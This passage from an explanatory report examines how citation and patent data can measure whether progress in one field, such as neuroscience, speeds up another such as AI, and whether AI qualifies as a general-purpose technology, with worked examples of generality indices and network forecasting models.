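The longest record of influence on AI comes from *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It follows AI's references from 1950 onwards using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, but modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. The paper also found that AI had come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

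The share of AI papers' references that go to another field may fall because AI researchers have stopped using its ideas, or because they still use them but cite the AI papers that adapted them. It may also fall because AI's own literature has grown so much. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI papers drew on neuroscience in one decade and 500 of 50,000 did so in a later one. The share of papers drawing on neuroscience would have fallen from 10% to 1%, even though their number rose fivefold.

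Neuroscientists disagree about which of these figures matters. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, has published a citation analysis of the link between the fields and two commentaries on it. One commentary argues that the rising absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers shows substantial influence. The other warns that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests tracking the people who carried ideas from one field to the other.

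The number of AI papers that cite neuroscience shows whether researchers are still bringing ideas from neuroscience into AI. Their share of all AI papers is a better guide to how much of AI research would change if neuroscience sped up, but it weights every paper equally. A single idea used in every AI model could matter more than 500 papers that nobody uses.

### Checking citations against the history of ideas

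The history of particular AI methods helps show where citation counts are accurate. Convolutional neural networks, which long dominated image recognition, are the strongest case for influence from neuroscience. In the mid-20th century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells early in the brain's visual system respond to simple features, such as edges, in small patches of a scene. Other cells combine these signals. As *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* recounts, this work inspired the Neocognitron, a layered pattern-recognition network that was the forerunner of modern convolutional networks.

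*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* points out that convolutional networks came not only from neuroscience but also from signal processing and from mathematical techniques for adjusting a network to reduce its errors. An engineer who uses one today will probably cite a recent computer science paper. The link to visual neuroscience may lie several citations back, where a table that counts only direct citations would miss it. Fontaine suggests counting how many citation steps separate one field from another, which would recover some of these older influences.

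Reward learning, known in AI as reinforcement learning, has a more complicated history. *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) traces it from Ivan Pavlov's experiments on animals, through a 1972 theory by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The central idea is that animals learn from surprise:

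new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − old expectation)

If an animal with a learning rate of 0.1 expects no reward and receives a reward of 1, its expectation rises to 0.1. Once it fully expects the reward, it learns nothing more from receiving it. AI systems use more elaborate versions of this rule to learn which actions lead to reward.

*Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* puts more weight on control theory and dynamic programming, which are branches of mathematics and engineering. It adds that the link to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, came later, when researchers found that dopamine cells signal the same kind of surprise that the algorithms calculate. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* says that work on animals helped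 create the algorithms, which then transformed research on dopamine.

Whether these citations show neuroscience influencing AI or the reverse depends on how neuroscience is defined. Pavlov, Rescorla and Wagner studied behaviour. A well-known definition by the AI researcher Demis Hassabis and colleagues, which Fontaine and colleagues quote, includes psychology in neuroscience. Under that definition, reward learning is a major contribution from neuroscience to AI. Under a narrower one, psychology influenced AI, and AI then influenced neuroscience.

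The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has much weaker links to the brain. Its main mechanism, attention, calculates how relevant each part of a text is to every other part. The paper on counterfactual reasoning notes that nobody derived this mechanism from the brain circuits that control human attention, although there are some parallels. An essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, calls transformers strikingly unlike brains because they have no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. For transformers, the low share of AI references that go to brain science seems to reflect neuroscience's influence accurately.

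### How much does AI still owe to neuroscience?

People disagree about how much neuroscience contributed to AI and whether AI would gain from borrowing more, but both sides agree that AI now takes fewer new ideas from neuroscience than it once did. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), which calls for more brain-inspired AI, says the flow has diminished as developers have turned to larger models and more data. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues describe the exchange as far less common than in the past and regard this as a missed opportunity.

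Hassabis and colleagues argued in a 2017 review that a better understanding of the brain could be vital to building intelligent machines. Zador and colleagues credit neuroscience with inspiring both convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. They think the next advances will come from studying how animals sense and act in the world, provided enough researchers understand both fields. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists more specific discoveries that AI developers could draw on, including a fast form of learning at the connections between neurons and the role of rhythmic brain activity.

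Zador makes the most ambitious argument in his earlier essay, *A critique of pure learning*, where he claims that only a machine structured much like a brain could closely match human abilities. Sceptics often say that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so intelligent machines need not resemble brains. Zador replies that people want a machine that closely matches human abilities, not one that is merely intelligent in some way, and he compares this to wanting an aircraft that can dive for fish or silently catch a mouse.

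The success of transformers counts against the strong form of this argument. Even *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* credits current models with human-like language and reasoning, and their design draws little on recent brain research. The weaker claim that copying the brain could make AI cheaper to run, more reliable or better at physical tasks remains plausible, even if it is not the only way to do so.

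Others doubt that neuroscience contributed much even in the past. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou takes a middle position in a published discussion, *Inspired, but not mimicking*. He says neuroscience can suggest which problems are worth tackling, but researchers usually need mathematics and engineering to solve them. He adds that turning findings about the brain directly into algorithms often brings little benefit.

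For measuring coupling, neuroscience's past influence on AI matters less than how much AI would gain if neuroscience advanced faster now. Even if AI would not exist without a model neuron from 1943, it could gain almost nothing from next year's brain research. Neuroscientists' recording capacity grew about a hundredfold from 2008 onwards, but AI researchers developed the transformer without using the new recordings, and even supporters of brain-inspired AI say that the flow of ideas from neuroscience slowed. This suggests that the elasticity of AI progress with respect to brain recording has been low over periods of ten to fifteen years.

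It could be higher over a longer period, since convolutional networks came to dominate image recognition about half a century after Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries. It could also rise if other technologies change. *The brain as a blueprint* argues that conventional computers are poorly suited to learning rules based on spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to communicate, and that chips modelled on the brain could run these rules with less energy. If so, some neuroscience discoveries may be of little use to AI until suitable hardware exists, and past citation trends would not predict that change.

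### What citations miss

Fontaine's search of titles and abstracts found that 3% of neuroscience papers since 1970 involved AI, which probably understates how much neuroscientists use it, especially now. A laboratory that traces neurons with AI software may mention the software only in the methods section, without citing the research behind it, and the search would miss that paper. When The Transmitter surveyed neuroscientists for *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), AI and deep learning featured prominently among the tools they considered most transformative in the previous five years.

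Other references are ceremonial, as when an AI paper opens with a famous study of the brain and then describes an unrelated method. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the digital computer is an extreme case. According to The Transmitter, its 49 pages contain a single citation, to a founding paper of computational neuroscience. Judged by citation shares, the modern computer would come entirely from neuroscience. Researchers can catch such cases by checking a sample of citations by hand and asking whether the authors would have designed their method differently without the cited work.

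Company research is harder to trace through citations because some of it is never published. Frank reports in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that companies have overtaken universities as the central hubs of AI research. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) found that AI papers involving companies were more influential than those from universities but covered a narrower range of topics and focused on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power.

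Klinger and colleagues also discuss why companies published so openly at the time. Publishing helped them attract talented researchers, and rivals could not easily exploit a technique without comparable data and computers. The largest companies also worked in neighbouring markets and competed little with each other. These incentives weaken when companies sell rival AI models, because a published method may help a direct competitor. If companies then publish less, citations from AI to neuroscience could fall even if their engineers read as much brain research as before.

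Tracking researchers' career moves can fill part of this gap, as the commentary in The Transmitter recommends. A researcher's move from a neuroscience laboratory to an AI company is often public even when the work that follows is secret. Neurotree, an online family tree of neuroscientists, already records who trained with whom, and such records could be extended to AI companies. A move shows only that someone could have brought an idea to the company, so we would still need interviews or technical documents to establish that the idea changed what the company built.

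## Testing whether AI is a general-purpose technology

Studies of AI and neuroscience measure one coupling at a time. If AI is a general-purpose technology, it is coupled with many fields, and faster progress in AI should lead to new inventions across much of the economy. Economists have tested whether AI is such a technology, using methods they first applied to computers and electricity, and AI scores well. But the tests measure how widely people use a technology and how much invention surrounds it. A technology can score highly on both without greatly speeding up progress in the fields that use it.

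### How a core technology and its uses improve each other

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 article. In their model, one industry improves a core technology, such as computer chips, and many other industries invent products that use it. Better chips let a medical company build a more useful scanner, which makes inventing scanners more profitable. Better scanners in turn increase the demand for chips, so improving chips becomes more profitable. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that more of one input raises the value of adding another.

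*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) explains why the loop matters for growth. Most innovations raise productivity once, then bring smaller and smaller gains from further investment. With a general-purpose technology, each round of invention prompts another. For example, people first used electricity mainly for street lighting and street railways, but most of the productivity growth came later, from household appliances and redesigned factories.

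Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also showed that both sides tend to invest too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip company puts effort z into better chips and a scanner company puts effort t into better scanners. Together they create:

value = 4z + 4t + zt

The term zt represents the complementarity, because each company's effort is worth more when the other's is higher. Effort costs the chip company z² and the scanner company t², and the companies split the value equally.

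Each company chooses the effort that earns it the most, given what the other does. The chip company's effort is z = 1 + t/4, where t is the scanner company's effort, and the scanner company's is t = 1 + z/4. Both equations hold only when each company's effort is about 1.3, which gives a combined profit of about 8.9. A single owner of both companies would choose an effort of 4 for each and earn 16. If either company raised its effort to 4 while the other stayed at 1.3, it would make a loss of about 2.7, because it would pay the whole cost of its effort and receive only half the value.

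The example has a coupling in each direction. If the scanner company raises its effort by 1% from 1.3, the chip company's best response is to raise its own by about 0.25%, an elasticity of 0.25.

The shortfall grows when many industries use the same core technology. When a scanner company buys more chips, chip makers have more reason to improve them. The improvements also help carmakers and banks, which do not pay the scanner company for that benefit. AI developers received a similar free benefit from video game players.

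### Turning the definition into measurements

Economists have measured each of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology with patents and, more recently, with job advertisements.

| Criterion | Measure using patents | Measure using job advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | How evenly citations to the technology's patents are spread over fields | How evenly advertisements mentioning the technology are spread over industries |
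| Continuing improvement | Growth in the technology's own patents | Number of research jobs, and their share of all jobs mentioning the technology |
| Invention in other fields | Growth and breadth of the patents that cite it | How evenly the research jobs are spread over industries |

The usual patent measure of wide use is the generality index:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is the share of a patent's citations that comes from one field. Suppose 50% of the citations come from medicine, 30% from transport and 20% from farming. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so generality is 0.62. If 90% came from medicine and 10% from transport, the squares would add up to 0.82 and generality would be only 0.18. Generality is the probability that two citations come from different fields if you pick one at random, put it back and pick again.

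Patents with few citations tend to look less general than they are. An invention that is equally useful in two fields has a true score of 0.5. If it has received only two citations so far, they are equally likely to come from the same field, which gives an index of 0, or from different fields, which gives 0.5. The index therefore averages 0.25, half the true value.

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology), correct for this by multiplying the index by N / (N − 1), where N is the number of citations. For patents with two citations, this doubles the score and raises the average to 0.5. The correction would raise a score of 0.62 to 0.69 for a patent with 10 citations, but only to 0.63 for one with 100. It works only on average, since a patent with two citations would still score either 0 or 1.

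The index also depends on how the patent office divides up technology, because it treats all fields as equally different. In the example with a score of 0.18, suppose the patent office split medicine into three classes and the citations from medicine fell equally among them. The shares would become 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, and the score would rise to 0.72, although nobody had used the invention in a new way. Hall and Trajtenberg found this problem in the US system, which has many chemical classes that amount to one large class but only one class for some branches of physics. As a result, chemical patents can seem more general than they are. They suggest giving less weight to citations between classes that often cite each other.

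### Computers passed the test and electricity failed

Hall and Trajtenberg used the index to look for general-purpose technologies among US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. They concentrated on the 780 most cited, because they expected the most important inventions to be among them. The highest scores went mostly to chemical patents, so the index did not pick out computing by itself. They also expected a general-purpose technology to have long delays between a patent and its citations, since it takes decades to spread, but long delays mainly picked out old, slow-moving technologies such as packaging.

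They then looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on all three of generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and growth in their patent class over the next five years. Twenty patents qualified, and 18 of them were in information and communication technology. Seven of these covered object-oriented or windows-based software, four covered internet commerce and communication, and only one covered semiconductor manufacturing. The two from other fields covered a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment, and absorbable surgical stitches.

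This fits the common view that computing was the general-purpose technology of the period, but the method made that result likely, because it required rapid growth and computing classes were growing fastest. Patenting also grew faster than the technology itself, because semiconductor companies had begun building up large collections of patents to fend off lawsuits and bargain with rivals. Hall and Trajtenberg called their exercise a "qualified success".

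Electricity is a better check on the method, because almost everyone agrees that it is a general-purpose technology. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, studied patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s and the citations they received from later patents. Electricity patents were unusually original, meaning they rarely cited earlier ones. But they scored lower on generality than patents in other fields and received fewer citations each, and those citations came sooner. Moser and Nicholas rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

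Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, argue that the patent data cannot support this conclusion. The citations date from 1976 to 2002, when nearly every industry already relied on electricity, so the inventor of a new washing machine had no reason to cite a patent on electric power. Some of the largest benefits of electricity came from changes that produced few patents, such as replacing a factory's central drive shaft with a motor on each machine, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of production. The study also lacked data on computers and communications, two of the main uses of electricity.

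Bekar and colleagues also question how Moser and Nicholas separated electricity from chemistry. One highly general patent covered an electric contact made from a silver-copper alloy. Moser and Nicholas attributed the patent's importance to a chemical discovery about the alloy, but the contact was still part of electrical technology.

*Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) avoided the long delay by using patents from electricity's own time instead of later citations. The share of US patents in electrical and electronic technology rose from about 2% in 1860 to almost 10% in 1930, and Petralia concluded that electricity met all three criteria. *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (Petralia, 2020) traces a technology's range of uses by searching the text of patents, which can find uses that inventors did not think worth citing.

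The contrast suggests that Moser and Nicholas's result is due more to the old citations than to electricity itself. Once a technology is everywhere, inventors stop citing it, so its success can lower its score. The same could happen to AI, since an engineer who uses a language model to design a pump is unlikely to cite a patent on language models.

Bekar and colleagues argue that patent data can never prove that a technology is not general-purpose, because the missing evidence might be in other data. This is logically correct, but if no technology can fail the test, passing it is not evidence that a technology is general-purpose. A pass is informative only if ordinary technologies usually do worse, so researchers need to run the same test on many technologies and compare the results.

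### How AI scores

AI patents score well on growth and generality under all four definitions compared earlier. But citations take about a decade to become informative, which is slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

Goldfarb and colleagues therefore studied job advertisements. Companies have to hire people before they can develop or adopt a technology, so their advertisements should show their plans before their patents do. The researchers searched advertisements posted on over 40,000 online job boards from 2010 to 2019 for 21 emerging technologies, including machine learning, blockchain, 3D printing, quantum computing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

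To measure how widely industries used each technology, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists also use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every industry has an equal share of the job advertisements, and close to 1 if one industry has nearly all of them. They calculated a second coefficient for research jobs alone, because a company that hires researchers is probably inventing something with the technology as well as buying it.

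Machine learning ranked at or near the top, along with natural language processing, data science, data mining, big data and business intelligence. Cloud computing and robotics scored fairly well on the research measures. Most of the other technologies did not appear to be on the way to becoming general-purpose. By 2019, the machine-learning group outscored telecommunications, which other researchers had already classified as a general-purpose technology. Telecommunications was more mature, however, so the comparison is not ideal.

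The measures based on job advertisements agreed closely with Petralia's patent measures and helped predict how a technology's patent measures would later change, beyond what its past patents could predict. This is good evidence that the advertisements contained early information about invention and did not only reflect fashion. Still, the method ranks technologies against each other and sets no threshold for counting as general-purpose. The data also end before large language models became widespread, so the study is now mainly useful as historical evidence that employers' demand for machine learning was already unusually broad in the 2010s.

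In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a working paper on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concludes that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria. According to the paper, it is likely to raise productivity substantially, particularly through the inventions it prompts, though not necessarily soon.

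PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports that more than 80% of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and that the citing patents consistently came from more technology fields than the cited ones. The 80% is hard to interpret without the figure for other patents of the same age.

The number of citing fields is weak evidence because many ordinary inventions would pass the same test. Suppose a patent in one field receives ten citations, nine from its own field and one from another. Its citing fields outnumber its original field by two to one, but its uncorrected generality index is only 0.18. PPC Land also reports that generative AI patents became more general over time. That finding is more informative, but it covers only patents filed before chatbots made generative AI popular.

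The tests also cover only half of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop. They can detect signs that AI prompts invention in other fields, but not signs that those inventions speed up AI. A researcher could test the second half by checking, for example, whether AI developers spend more on research after medical companies find new uses for their models. Without that evidence, we can say that AI has the breadth of a general-purpose technology, but not how much its users' inventions speed up AI.

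### AI as a method of invention

Some technologies can be useful in every industry without making research faster, while others give researchers a new way to make discoveries. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches gave hybrid corn as an example of the second kind. Plant breeders had a technique for breeding new varieties suited to each region, rather than a single superior variety, and Griliches called this the invention of a method of inventing.

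In 2018, the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued that deep learning, the branch of AI based on large neural networks, might be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. Scientists in many fields need to find patterns in large amounts of data and predict which experiments will work, and deep learning can help with both. In 2022, Stefano Bianchini, Moritz Müller and Pierre Pelletier described AI as an emerging general method of invention, though they considered its effect on discovery uncertain.

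The difference matters because a method of invention changes a field's growth rate. If a field's technology improves by 5% a year, a tool that makes its products 10% better gives a single gain of 10%, while a research method that makes its progress 10% faster raises the growth rate to 5.5%. After 20 years the two gains are about equal, but after 50 years the faster research has made the products about 27% better than they would otherwise have been. In the terms used for coupling, only the research method produces a lasting change in the field's pace.

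The first question is whether scientists in many fields use AI. In *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, Jian Gao and Dashun Wang examined this using 74.6 million papers published from 1960 to 2019 in 19 disciplines. They collected two- and three-word phrases from AI papers, such as "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network", and searched for them in the titles and abstracts of papers in each field. A field's score for a given year depends on how often its papers contain these phrases, weighted by how common each phrase is in AI research.

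Scores rose in a wide range of disciplines, including physics, biology and economics, and rose especially sharply after 2015. The score for computer science rose from 0.5% in 2000 to 1.3% in 2019. These percentages measure how often phrases appear, not the share of papers that used AI.

Gao and Wang also checked whether scientists were adopting new AI methods or catching up with old ones. They recalculated the scores for 2015 to 2019 using only phrases from AI papers published before 2015, and kept the weights fixed. The results differed substantially from the original scores, which suggests that recent advances in AI contributed to the rise. This comes closer to evidence of coupling than a count of AI papers does, because it connects the rise with changes in AI itself. But researchers sometimes give new names to old methods, and the calculation cannot distinguish these from new abilities.

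A second measure estimates where AI could be useful, even if scientists do not yet use it there. Gao and Wang took verb-noun pairs, such as "extract feature" and "detect object", from the titles of AI papers and patents as a rough list of what AI can do. They made similar lists of the tasks in 292 scientific fields and measured how much each overlapped with the AI list. Among fields outside computer science, biological systems ranked seventh. This field includes AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

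The estimates of potential use correlated closely with those of actual use (0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This may mean that scientists adopt AI where it suits their work. But a field where many people already use AI will also have more titles that sound like AI research, which would raise both estimates. The measure also relies on wording alone, and AI may "improve prediction" in one field but be of little help in another that has less data.

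Use of AI varied within disciplines. Medicine as a whole did not rank among the highest, but nuclear medicine, optometry and medical physics had high scores. Almost every discipline, including sociology and economics, had some fields with high scores. An average for a whole discipline can therefore obscure the fields most strongly coupled to AI.

The spread of AI also seems to depend on people who can bring it into a field. Outside computer science, field specialists wrote about 40% of AI papers without computer scientists and about a third with them. Collaboration was more common in disciplines that used AI more. Fields that moved from low to high scores also tended to have more collaboration and more AI teaching. As in neuroscience, a shortage of people who can introduce AI could limit how much a field gains from better AI.

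It is harder to judge from these data whether AI improves research. In most disciplines, papers that contained AI phrases were more likely to be among the 5% most cited in their field and year. This advantage was often larger in disciplines that used less AI. Gao and Wang describe their analyses as correlational, and the pattern has other plausible explanations. Teams that adopt AI early may have more money or skill, and papers on a fashionable method may attract citations whatever their findings.

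*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* reports a narrowing of topics, which is another reason for caution. If many scientists use AI to work faster on the same well-studied problems, each may publish more while the field explores less. Progress on those problems could still be much faster. But because AI would help mainly with certain kinds of problem within each discipline, it would be a less general method of invention than its presence in every discipline suggests.

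### Recognising a general-purpose technology early

Critics can object that economists recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but that nobody can say exactly when. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to be widely used. A history that includes computers but leaves out fuel cells makes success look easier to predict than it was.

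The objection is strongest against claims about a technology's distant future. Researchers no longer have to rely entirely on such claims for AI, because they can directly observe its wide use and continued improvement. They have less evidence on how much invention AI will eventually prompt in other fields. Bekar and colleagues point out that analysts can recognize a technology's potential early, as they did with biotechnology and nanotechnology, but cannot tell from potential alone when the technology will have large effects.

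### Why breadth is not the same as speed

Knowing that AI is a general-purpose technology would not tell us how much it speeds up other fields. For example, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early 20th century, and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread.

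In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau found that US productivity growth tended to be lower during the spread of electricity and information technology than at other times. They date the electrical era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971. One explanation is that companies must first spend years on new equipment, training and ways of working. But the choice of dates affects the result, and Bekar and colleagues object that electricity kept enabling new technologies long after 1930, so ending its era that year leaves out many of its benefits.

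Local evidence is more favourable. Petralia found that the spread of electrical inventions raised incomes and wages in US counties between 1860 and 1930. This does not necessarily conflict with the international comparison, because places that were inventing with electricity may have gained while the average factory that installed it gained little or only much later.

Bekar and colleagues argue that economists should not expect every general-purpose technology to cause a productivity slowdown or surge. Lasers are used everywhere from shops to hospitals and made many new products possible, but they fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. On this view, AI could be a general-purpose technology even if productivity does not jump, and we cannot predict a particular jump from classifying it as one.

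The generality index has the same limitation. An invention with 10 citations, split five, three and two among three fields, has an uncorrected score of 0.62. So does one with 10,000 citations split 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000. Even the number of citations does not show how much faster the citing fields advanced. A technology that sped up a hundred fields by 0.1% each would look far more general than one that sped up two fields by 30% each. To find the elasticity for each field, researchers need to measure that field's progress directly and estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI.

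## Testing whether growth in one field predicts growth in another

If AI speeds up neuroscience, knowing how fast AI has been growing should help us forecast neuroscience. To test this for any pair of fields, researchers first forecast field A from its own past growth, then make a second forecast that also uses the past growth of field B, which A draws on. If the second forecast is more accurate, B's growth contains information about A's future that A's history does not. Economists call this Granger causality, after Clive Granger. The name is misleading, because B can help to forecast A without affecting it.

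The first forecast is needed because many fields keep growing at roughly their usual pace. Suppose patents in A have grown by 5% a year for a decade, and patents in B by 8%. B's steady growth doesn't improve on a forecast of A based on A's own 5% record. B passes the test only if changes in its growth help predict changes in A's, for example if A tends to speed up after B does.

### Predicting patents from upstream fields

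A field is upstream of another if it supplies knowledge that the other, downstream field uses. In *Innovation Network* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr used 1.8 million US patents to test whether a burst of patenting upstream leads to more patenting downstream.

They started with patents from 1975 to 1994 and calculated how often each field cited every other field's patents in each of the ten years after the invention. They then used these citation rates to predict each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004. As a made-up example, suppose every 100 sensor patents typically received five citations from robotics patents in their seventh year. If inventors applied for 2,000 sensor patents in 1990, these would add 100 to the prediction for robotics in 1997. Adding up these contributions across the previous ten years and every other field that robotics cites shows how much recent work robotics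 inventors have to build on.

Among 36 broad fields, a 10% higher prediction went with about 8% more patents, and the predictions explained about 55% of the variation in patenting. Large fields tend to stay large, which makes such predictions look better than they are. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore removed each field's average and each year's average from the data, to test whether a field patented more than usual after the fields upstream of it had done so. A 10% higher prediction still went with 8.5% more patents, though the predictions explained only 14% of the variation within fields.

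In a repeat of the test with 353 narrower fields, a 10% higher prediction went with only 3% to 4% more patents. A researcher could therefore report an elasticity of about 0.85 or one of about 0.3 to 0.4, depending on how finely the patent classes divide technology. Both figures describe the combined effect of all upstream fields, and the effect of any single field would usually be much smaller.

Acemoglu and colleagues divided each narrow field's upstream fields into three groups: the ten it cited most, the next ten and the rest. Patenting in the top ten predicted later patenting in that field, with an elasticity of about 0.3. The estimates for the other two groups were close to zero and not statistically significant. Faster progress in a distant field may still help, but only after it has changed the fields in between.

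They also tested whether patenting in downstream fields predicted a field's growth. If a general boom had lifted related fields together, or if downstream demand had driven the growth, downstream patenting should have predicted it at least as well as upstream patenting did. Upstream patenting was the better predictor. This is better evidence that knowledge passes from one field to another than a correlation between neighbouring fields, which would be the same in either direction.

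### A model of fields that build on each other

The number of patents in a field changes slowly, so it is fairly easy to predict. Growth rates are much more erratic, so predicting them is a harder test of a method. Pichler and colleagues studied growth in about 650 fields, using the patent citation table described earlier.

For each field, the study calculated the average growth of the other fields it cites, giving more weight to those it cites more. If a field sends 75% of its outside citations to a field growing by 4% and 25% to one growing by 8%, the weighted average is 5%. Fields tended to grow quickly when the fields they cited were growing quickly. This relationship held for growth measured over one, five and ten years, and generally became stronger over the decades after 1947.

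To check whether the correlation could have arisen by chance, they built 1,000 randomised networks. Each field kept the same set of citation shares, but the shares were assigned to randomly chosen fields. A field that sent 75% of its outside citations to chips, for example, might send them to footwear instead. Across these networks, the average correlation was close to zero, so the original result depends on which fields cite which. But a field's growth and its neighbours' growth were measured over the same years, so the correlation shows that linked fields grow together, not that one leads the other.

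Pichler and colleagues explained the pattern with an equation for how fast a field produces new knowledge:

new knowledge in field i = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × K₁^(βWᵢ₁) × K₂^(βWᵢ₂) × …

Here R is field i's research effort, and each K is the stock of knowledge in one of the fields, which include field i itself. W is the share of field i's citations that go to that field, and θ reflects how easy progress is in field i. The elasticity of new knowledge with respect to research effort is α, and the total elasticity with respect to all the stocks of knowledge is β. If β is 0.5 and a field sends 20% of its citations to chips, 1% more knowledge about chips raises the field's output of new knowledge by 0.1%.

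The model has a steady state in which each field's knowledge grows at a constant rate. This requires new knowledge to grow as fast as the existing stock, which gives a simpler equation:

growth of field i = α × growth of its research effort + β × average growth of the fields it cites

The average again includes field i itself and gives each field a weight equal to its citation share.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two fields. They set α and β to 0.5, and each field sends half its citations to itself and half to the other. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first field and 5% in the second. The fields' average growth is 3.5%, so the first grows by 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 3.5% = 2.75%, and the second by 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 3.5% = 4.25%. The table also shows what happens if research growth in the first field doubles.

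| | Growth of research effort | Progress without links | Progress with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| First field, before | 2% | 2% | 2.75% |
| Second field, before | 5% | 5% | 4.25% |
| First field, after | 4% | 4% | 4.25% |
| Second field, after | 5% | 5% | 4.75% |

When the fields are linked, the second field's growth rate rises from 4.25% to 4.75% without extra research in that field. The first field's growth rate rises by about 55% and the second's by about 12%, so the elasticity of the second with respect to the first is about 0.22.

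The links also slow the second field's growth from 5% to 4.25%, because the citation shares must add up to 1. In this model, a field that cites a slower neighbour relies less on its own faster-growing knowledge. In reality, a neighbour's knowledge may add to what a field already has.

### What the network estimates mean

When Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to the patent data, they estimated β at 0.85 using growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. These estimates mean that if all the fields a technology cites, including itself, grew one percentage point faster, the technology would grow 0.85 to 0.94 points faster. They are not estimates of the elasticity of one field with respect to another.

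The direct effect of any one field is much smaller. If 5% of a field's citations go to AI and β is 0.94, one extra percentage point of AI growth would directly add about 0.05 points to that field's growth. Indirect effects through other fields would add more.

The indirect effects can be very large when β is close to 1. In the model, if research effort grew faster in every field by the same amount, the total benefit would be 1 / (1 − β) times the direct benefit. This multiplier is 2 in the two-field example, about 7 when β is 0.85 and about 17 when it is 0.94. A small error in β can therefore greatly change the predicted benefits of research.

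There is good reason to suspect that β is too high. The main model compares each field's growth with its neighbours' growth in the same years, but unlike Acemoglu and colleagues' test, it does not remove changes that affect all fields in a given year. If the patent office cleared a backlog and granted 10% more patents in every field, each field would seem to grow along with its neighbours, and the model would attribute at least part of that growth to the network.

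### How much the forecasts improved

Forecasting years that were not used to estimate the model is a stronger test than fitting past data well. Pichler and colleagues estimated the model using patents granted up to 2002, then forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these forecasts with those from a standard statistical method that uses only a field's own history.

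They measured the gain as the standard method's percentage error minus the network model's. For example, if a field produced 1,000 patents, and the standard method predicted 1,500 while the network model predicted 1,300, the errors were 50% and 30%, and the gain was 20 percentage points.

The model produced two sets of forecasts. The first used the actual future growth of each field's neighbours, which nobody could have known in 2002. The second used only information available at that time.

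| | Neighbours' future growth known | Neighbours' future growth unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields with a positive average gain | 86% | 63% |
| Fields with a statistically significant gain | 69% | 41% |
| Fields with a statistically significant loss | 6% | 18% |

With the neighbours' growth as an input, the model's average gain was only about 3 points in the first year but reached about 63 points in 2009. This fits the idea that knowledge takes years to spread. The increase may also be partly because forecasts based on a field's own history get worse over longer periods, which leaves more room for improvement.

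The 20-point gain matters more to a forecaster, because it doesn't depend on knowing the future. But it is an average, and the network made forecasts significantly worse in almost one field in five. Someone forecasting a particular field, such as neuroscience, would need to check how well the model worked there.

Some of the gain may also come from averaging, because the model combines a field's own underlying growth with that of fields up to three citation steps away. Averaging across similar fields often improves a forecast by smoothing out random ups and downs, even if the fields have no effect on each other. Pichler and colleagues could have measured this by repeating the forecasts with their shuffled networks, but in the main analysis they used those networks only to test the correlations.

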